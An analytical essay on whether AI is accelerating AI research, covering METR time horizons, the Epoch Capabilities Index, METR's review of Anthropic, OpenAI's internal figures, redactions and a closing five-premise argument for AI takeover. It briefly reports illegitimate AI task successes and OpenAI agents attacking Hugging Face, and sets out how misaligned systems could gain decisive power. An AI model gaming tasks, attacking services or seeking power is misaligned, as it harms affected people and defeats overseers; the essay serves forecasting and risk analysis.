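GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a wider problem with illegitimate successes. According to Metavert, METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

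By September METR was relying on other tests. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest in AI training and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon work. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

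### Extending the trend to a year of work

Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours multiplies the horizon by 167, which takes about 7.4 doublings. The table starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shows when the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, for the central estimate and both ends of METR's confidence interval.

| Doubling time | From 66 hours | From 12 hours | From 5 hours |
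|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | April 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4 months (close to the trend since 2023) | September 2027 | July 2028 | December 2028 |
| 7 months (original trend since 2019) | December 2028 | May 2030 | February 2031 |

The choice of trend moves the central date by two and a half years, and uncertainty about a single AI system's score moves it by 11 months to a little over two years.

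Requiring an 80% success rate makes the dates later still. Todd puts Opus 4.6 at tasks of about one hour at that success rate, which gives a date of October 2029 if task length doubles every four months. Starting from Mythos Preview's four hours in April 2026 gives April 2029 at the same rate of doubling.

All of these dates assume steady doubling. Todd says many people expect the doubling to speed up, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied under his post that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a multi-week feature can't necessarily guide a million-line project over several years as well as a senior one.

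### A one-year horizon is not an automated researcher

If an AI reaches a one-year horizon in 2028, it would still fail half the tasks of that length, and a company would want a higher success rate before handing over a year's work. If insiders are ten times faster than METR's testers, a one-year task would also take the employee the AI is supposed to replace only about five weeks.

The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgment they need. None involves working or competing with other agents. Few require an AI to make good use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. AI research involves everything these tasks lack or limit, most obviously when a team chooses which experiments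 to run with its limited computing power.

Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. That sample is a bigger problem for the estimated time horizons than for their growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. The benchmark's omission of some kinds of work is a more serious problem, because correcting the human times would not fix it.

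METR has also tried to measure research ability more directly by comparing the costs of AI and human work. It gave six AI models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Human contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction now costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR calls the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the highest would pay for about 22 hours of human work at the rate METR assumed.

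The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and newer models might do better. Still, people were the better value on larger budgets, even though the contest has a clear goal and an automatic score, the conditions that suit AI best.

An AI without a one-year horizon could also speed up research a great deal if a company can divide its projects into week-long pieces and let people connect them. The company would still need its researchers, so it would not have reached the superhuman AI researcher milestone, but it could build the next model sooner.

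### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one set of software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, draws on 37 benchmarks.

Averaging the results would not work, because AI systems have taken different tests and some tests are harder than others. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, which estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a version for individual maths questions. If system i has ability θᵢ, and question j has difficulty bⱼ and discrimination aⱼ (how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones), then

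P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1, a system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 equal four doublings in just under 14 months, or one about every three and a half months. This agrees with METR's recent trends but doesn't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models.

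Measured progress also depends on the mix of benchmarks. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale showed it in line with the existing trend.

### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning programming test. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an upward bend means growth is faster than exponential.

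The researchers compared eight curves:

- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest
- a line with at most one bend, wherever the data put it
- a line with a slowly growing slope
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a finite date

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the comparison tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. Each curve was fitted to the early results, and its errors were measured over the following six months. The process was then repeated with one more result added each time. Observations were also dropped to check whether a different curve would then perform best.

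On three of the four measures, progress from 2023 onwards sped up instead of following a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best across all three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. But only about a year of WeirdML results predate reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected.

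Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, but it can't separate their effect from that of other changes made in the same few months. Companies were also using more computing power to run each model and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated.

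The pair of lines that did best in Epoch AI's April test describes a change in 2024 to a faster but steady rate, which is different from an intelligence explosion. A hyperbola would mean much earlier dates. Epoch AI could not rule out every curve that keeps bending upwards, because several did nearly as well on individual measures, and the test could not cover anything after April. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with a jump at Mythos, but says Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

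### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam argues against these graphs using results that AI companies have begun to publish from their own work. He calculates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success at OpenAI, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert Epoch AI's index into a time horizon are 33 and 41 times longer. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long. He says the gap is growing, because the 80% time horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

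OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. The table below uses METR's type of curve, drawn through those two bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

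| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's. The match is partly luck, because he had more of the data and adjusted it upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. But it supports his claim that horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks.

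His claim about growth depends on the success rate. At 80% the horizon hardly grew in seven months, but at 50% it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 50% row is also more reliable, because its October value is close to the tasks OpenAI measured, while both 80% values are far below them.

Impossible tasks would help explain the difference. If one task in ten is impossible, an AI must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% to reach 50%. Naam tried to correct for this and says his conclusions still hold. The mix of tasks may also have changed. If researchers gave their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, success rates would understate progress.

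A single time horizon also hides large differences in performance between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

METR had already estimated that insiders might be up to ten times faster than its testers, so some of the gap between benchmarks and real work was to be expected. Removing a factor of ten shrinks the gap from 33 times to about three. Even the full gap amounts to five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close a constant gap. If a one-year METR task takes an insider 200 hours, and the 50% horizon at OpenAI keeps doubling every five months from its October level, it would reach 200 hours in mid-2029, about a year later than in the four-month row of the earlier table. At the pace of the 80%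 horizon, the same task would remain out of reach for well over a decade. Two months of data from one company are not enough to determine which pace to extrapolate.

Google published figures for only one period, so Naam's evidence on growth comes from OpenAI alone. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. He also criticizes Anthropic for having METR redact the most important evidence from its November report. That report is about Anthropic, so its conclusions and Naam's could both be right if Anthropic and OpenAI differ.

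OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the difference means. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that AI falls short on open-ended work, and he welcomed METR's move towards testing AI on such work.

### Tasks that need judgment

Two tests in METR's November update concern work that a computer can't easily score. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, AI systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

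AI systems are getting better at designing evaluations. The best designs, from systems such as Claude Opus 5.5, now earn the grade "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research and requires some of the research taste that the AI Futures Project's model tries to estimate. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Two grades a year apart don't provide a doubling time that could be extended to 2029.

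## Studies inside AI companies of how much AI speeds up research

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure what AI systems can do, but not how much sooner a company builds its next model because its researchers use AI. Only the companies have the data to measure that. In November 2026, after examining Anthropic that autumn, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The same month, OpenAI published a study of its own research and reported that its progress was only about a sixth faster on a similar measure. The forecasts that moved to 2027 that month depend heavily on METR's estimate.

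### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The data they saw, according to the list that TheZvi quotes, included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
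- the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency and its use of computing power for training
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much faster staff thought AI made them
- code output and spending on AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

They also held about fifteen interviews on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring research acceleration met with them often and did some of the data collection and analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

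In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

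### What METR found

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's summary of this result, which is that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before it.

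That interval accounts for noise in the data but not for different ways of analysing them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

METR's main conclusion, a judgement based on the redacted evidence as well as the index, is that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, though they disagreed with one another and remained very uncertain.

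METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, too little computing power for training or experiments, or a limit on how far algorithms can improve. Whether such bottlenecks exist largely determines whether the acceleration continues. METR saw no evidence of a significant one, but it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's reasoning.

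The size of the result surprised people at METR. According to TheZvi, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR was doubtful because improvements get harder to find and progress depends partly on computing power, so doubling the pace would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input. Since the team expected a smaller effect, confirmation bias probably doesn't explain the result.

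Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research had been approaching a factor of two for months. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report.

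METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

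Later in the autumn Anthropic published an estimated speedup of 1.7x with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9x is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models. Both figures come from the same company's index, so their closeness is weak evidence that either is right.

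### From benchmark growth to the effect of AI

The 1.9x figure is a ratio of two growth rates, so a low earlier rate raises it just as a high recent rate does, and the earlier rate depends on the start date chosen. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year until the end of 2024 and by 20 points a year after that. Comparing growth after October 2025 with average growth from March 2024 to October 2025 would show an acceleration of about 1.4x, even though the growth rate did not change in October 2025.

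This could have happened to some extent, because Epoch AI linked the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which companies introduced during the baseline period. If Anthropic's growth rate had already risen by early 2025, part of the 1.9x reflects a change in how companies train models, whether or not AI helped with the research.

Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of its acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies, which a company can do by adopting methods proven elsewhere. METR's lower figure of 1.4x fits this explanation, because it includes other developers' models and so depends less on Anthropic's history.

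METR offered two interpretations of the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make 1.9x a poor guide to how much faster it now improves. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores would distort the comparison. To find out which is right, an outsider would need to test old and new models from several companies on tasks that none of the companies had trained for.

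Tuning to benchmarks is a problem even within one company. METR said one reason its estimate of the acceleration might be too high was the index's focus on easily checked tasks, which companies can train for directly. It said the estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints the reasons for a low estimate in German.

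Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The other possible causes besides AI are computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli pointed out, and spending on everything else. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

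METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to October 2026, by which time it thought AI's contribution had grown, whereas the 1.9x is an average over the whole year. An estimate of AI's present effect should therefore apply the 80% to METR's judgement of the current pace, about 2x, as Lifland and colleagues did to get their 1.7x.

The table shows how much that result depends on METR's two uncertain numbers. It assumes that the effects of AI and of other causes multiply, so if half of a 2x acceleration is due to AI, AI and the other causes each contribute a factor of 1.41.

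| Overall acceleration | If AI causes half of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

An AI speedup of 1.14x adds less than two months of progress to each year, and one of 2.41x adds about seventeen. METR called its 80% estimate very uncertain and said neither 1.3x nor 3x would be surprising, so its report is compatible with most of this range.

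Staff surveys do little to narrow the uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the company.

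METR (2026) had made similar complaints in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, where it objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even so, it described the interviews and surveys in November as consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. That agreement adds little, because so many different answers would be consistent with a doubling.

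### Why making staff twice as productive does not double the pace

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes two working days instead of four weeks, and the project takes 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7x.

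OpenAI raised the same issue in its first report on research acceleration in September. It warned that tasks which are hard to automate could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Computing power could also become a tighter limit, because a researcher who starts a second project while waiting for the first needs chips for both.

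A standard economic formula makes this more precise:

pace = (u × L)^w × C^(1 − w)

Here L is the number of researchers, u is how many times more productive AI makes them, and C is the computing power available for experiments. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the pace of research depends on researchers' work rather than computing power. If w is 0.5, doubling researchers' productivity raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Doubling the pace would require making them four times as productive.

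With the same weight, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x means AI has made researchers about 2.9 times as productive. The 12x productivity gain from the Slack polls would mean an acceleration of about 3.5x, above the range METR considered unsurprising. For that gain to produce an acceleration of only 1.7x, the weight w would have to be about 0.21. So if METR's estimate is about right, the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, their work matters much less than computing power, or both.

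The formula implies that enough people could make up for any shortage of chips, which is unrealistic and pushes its estimate of the speedup up. But it also treats C as fixed, which pushes the estimate down, because an AI that finds a way to run an experiment with less computing power is in effect adding to C.

Code output is easier to count than productivity, but it has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what this might mean. Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job. Yet under every economic model he tried, Kwa (2026) found that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, an assumption that AI-written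 code could easily violate. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. (He also noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.)

Even if Kwa is right, his result is about researchers' productivity, which is only one input to progress. With a weight of 0.5, researchers who are a little over twice as productive would speed up progress by about 1.4x or 1.5x.

### What OpenAI found in its own research

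OpenAI published its second report on research acceleration on 18 November. In it, OpenAI estimated that frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

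Use of AI agents grew far more than that. The average researcher ran half an agent-workday per day in May and 5.7 in October, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth were running at least 16. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's agents would have cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and those of the heaviest tenth of users would have cost $23,000 or more.

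These numbers show how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, but they are weak evidence of how much research gets done. When OpenAI released similar figures in September, it cautioned that more lines of code do not necessarily mean more research progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but OpenAI linked the rise to both its coding agent, Codex, and more available computing power.

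OpenAI tried to get around this by asking 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A trade-off like this is harder to exaggerate than a claim to be 12 times as productive, although nobody had to give anything up.

The formula from the previous section combines the two answers. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without agents, agents make each person 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as productive. If the same gain also makes up for losing 30% of the computing power, then w is about 0.41, and agents multiply the pace of research by 1.67^0.41, or about 1.23.

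That is much closer to the small rise on OpenAI's index than to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The calculation is rough and relies on hypothetical answers, and three months is too short for a team to feel all the effects of losing its agents. Staff who imagined going back to last year's agents, rather than having none, would also have understated the total effect. Still, the calculation shows that people can value AI very highly at work while it speeds up overall progress by only about a quarter.

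Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another small poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

OpenAI also asked researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the staff who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named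 for both models.

Staff thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, and some complained of "AI slop" that needed close checking. One pretraining researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. A few recollections about two models can't establish a trend, but one would expect the first signs of AI contributing research taste to appear in accounts like these. The AI Futures Project's model treats research taste as the main obstacle after coding.

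### Why the two results differ

The two studies use related indexes but make different comparisons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the analysis | METR, with help from Anthropic's staff | OpenAI |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Compared with | Anthropic's own earlier growth | Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 |
| Ratio of growth rates | 1.9 (1.4 with all developers' models) | 1.17 |

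OpenAI's comparison understates any recent acceleration, because Epoch AI's period includes most of OpenAI's. If Epoch AI's 14 points a year is an average over two years, and progress in the second year was 16.4 points, then progress in the first year was 11.6 points and the acceleration from one year to the next was 1.4x. This matches METR's figure for all developers. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation mixes two versions of the index, but the calculation shows that different baselines could account for a large part of the gap.

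Random error could explain more of the difference. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates as low as 1.1x, below OpenAI's ratio. Both companies may have sped up by about the same modest amount, and METR's central estimate may be too high.

The companies may also really differ. Anthropic might have found better ways to use AI in research, or it might have had more catching up to do. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It also moved researchers into safety and alignment, where documented working time rose by 77% between January and September. Both changes could have slowed the growth of its scores, regardless of how useful its agents are.

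AI could have contributed a lot even if the index shows only a small rise. If new improvements are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI. If it would have fallen to 12 points a year, for example, then AI made progress 1.37 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, even though the index shows a rise of only 1.17x. Likewise, AI could have contributed more than all of the acceleration observed at Anthropic.

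To compare the two companies properly, researchers would need to score their models on the same index over the same months, measure each company against its own past, and know how much computing power each used for experiments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's activity figures alone do not establish faster scientific progress. OpenAI's index figure measures the outcome, but nobody has published a comparison that holds the other causes constant.

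### The redactions and METR's independence

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. They can see the index result and METR's description of the evidence it was not allowed to discuss, but not the more detailed estimates of acceleration, the analysis of bottlenecks, or the data behind METR's view that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

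With more disclosure, outside economists could have tested whether spending explains the acceleration, and the forecasters who converted METR's 80% into an AI-attributable figure could have seen where the 80% came from. Disclosure would not have settled everything, though. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how it fit together.

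Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement defending them by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He thought the redactions were the right decision, though Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

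That argument is reasonable for a list of techniques but weaker for an aggregate figure, such as the growth of computing power for experiments. Such a figure would help outsiders judge METR's conclusion and give a competitor much less to copy. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and said OpenAI had set the standard for transparency. TheZvi credited Anthropic with allowing the investigation at all, but wanted Congress to see the full report and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

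Because so much depends on METR's judgement, its independence matters more than usual. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and free tokens (the units of text in which companies measure and charge for AI use) from Anthropic and other companies. It used most of the tokens for this project on data analysis. The access is probably more important, because METR could not do this work without a company's permission and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

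McCandlish said METR's staff "had complete independence to form their own conclusions", and that many of those conclusions matched his own. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence of that independence. In May it wrote that Anthropic's earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it said the August report understated the acceleration.

It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might welcome a doubled pace of progress. The result also supports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down. But it contradicts what Anthropic had told the public in August and gives regulators a reason to scrutinize the company.

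McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of its progress and where it stands relative to its safety policy. The analysis would be most useful to outsiders if it also included the index scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the growth in its computing power for experiments. Other researchers could then choose their own start date and see how much of the 1.9x remains.

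## The argument from automated research to takeover, and the objections

METR's report, if it is right, shows that AI has made research at one company faster. A takeover is a much larger claim, and the argument for it depends on things that no benchmark measures. Christiano spent three evenings in Toronto on it. Ajeya Cotra argues along similar lines, and so does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. The argument has five premises:

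1. AI that automates AI research will soon lead to systems far beyond human experts.
2. Current training does not reliably give those systems the aims their developers intend.
3. People cannot verify what aims the systems have.
4. Such systems could gain decisive power if they tried.
5. People would not stop them in time.

This route ends in a takeover only if all five are true, so a critic needs to refute just one, and the critics disagree about which. Erdil doubts the first. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has argued that we may already have something like AGI, but in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* he puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing. According to Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI, expects recursive self-improvement within a year but thinks rival systems and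 markets will keep any one AI in check. Kaplan's and Narayanan's views therefore don't support a forecast of slow AI progress.

### More researchers, same chips

Christiano long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but in September he gave a much darker assessment, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Progress in mathematics then added to his alarm. He told a Toronto audience that AI had brought more advances in the field in October than the whole previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and does about 40% now. Infobae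 reports that in two months he raised his odds of a sustained acceleration from even to about two in three, based on data he called low-confidence.

In the longer term, he envisions billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He got there by asking what another four years like the period since 2018 would bring, which gives a date of late 2030. Progress would have to speed up for such systems to arrive within his three-year window, so the 2029 date depends more on the feedback loop than on the existing trend.

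A computer can check a formal mathematical proof with little computation, but testing an idea for training a better machine learning model requires training one, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Christiano accepts that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but points out that it also gets far more money and attention, because automating AI research is a major goal of AI companies.

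Erdil's objection starts with computing power. In Patel's debate, he doubted the software-only singularity, in which the loop continues through many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He doesn't rule it out, but he thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, imagines AI compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year (Patel, 2026). Those models came out a little over six years apart, so progress would have to run at about six times its historical pace. We can roughly estimate the research labour this would take with the previous section's formula, where w is the weight of researchers' work compared with computing power for experiments. If the chips stay the same, a company would need 36 times as much research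 labour if w is 0.5, and nearly 7,800 times as much if w is 0.2. A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore need the work of 36,000 people in the first case and almost eight million in the second.

A company whose AI could do the job might reach the first number by running more copies. The second is much harder to reach, even with a formula that overstates how easily labour can replace chips. So much of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

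Kokotajlo replied that limits such as data inefficiency (AI needing many more examples than a person to learn the same thing) would disappear as progress accelerated. This reasoning is circular if data inefficiency prevents the acceleration, but not if AI can learn AI research from the data it already has and is short of data only in other fields. The relevant objection would then be Tadepalli's doubt about the step to top-expert-dominating AI.

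Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But Patel says most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. If so, an AI that is good at machine learning could do it too. However, the study covers only public pretraining data, and later stages of training may depend more on specialists.

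A reader, Cindy Wu, raised the harder problem that an AI can improve a score only after somebody has turned a vague goal into a score that is hard to game. She thinks that is most of the work. Patel proposed several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The first measures pretraining well but is little evidence of whether a system can run a project. Passing the last would be impressive, but researchers would learn almost nothing from the test until a system came close. METR's finding that AI cannot yet design useful evaluations of AI also supports Wu's view.

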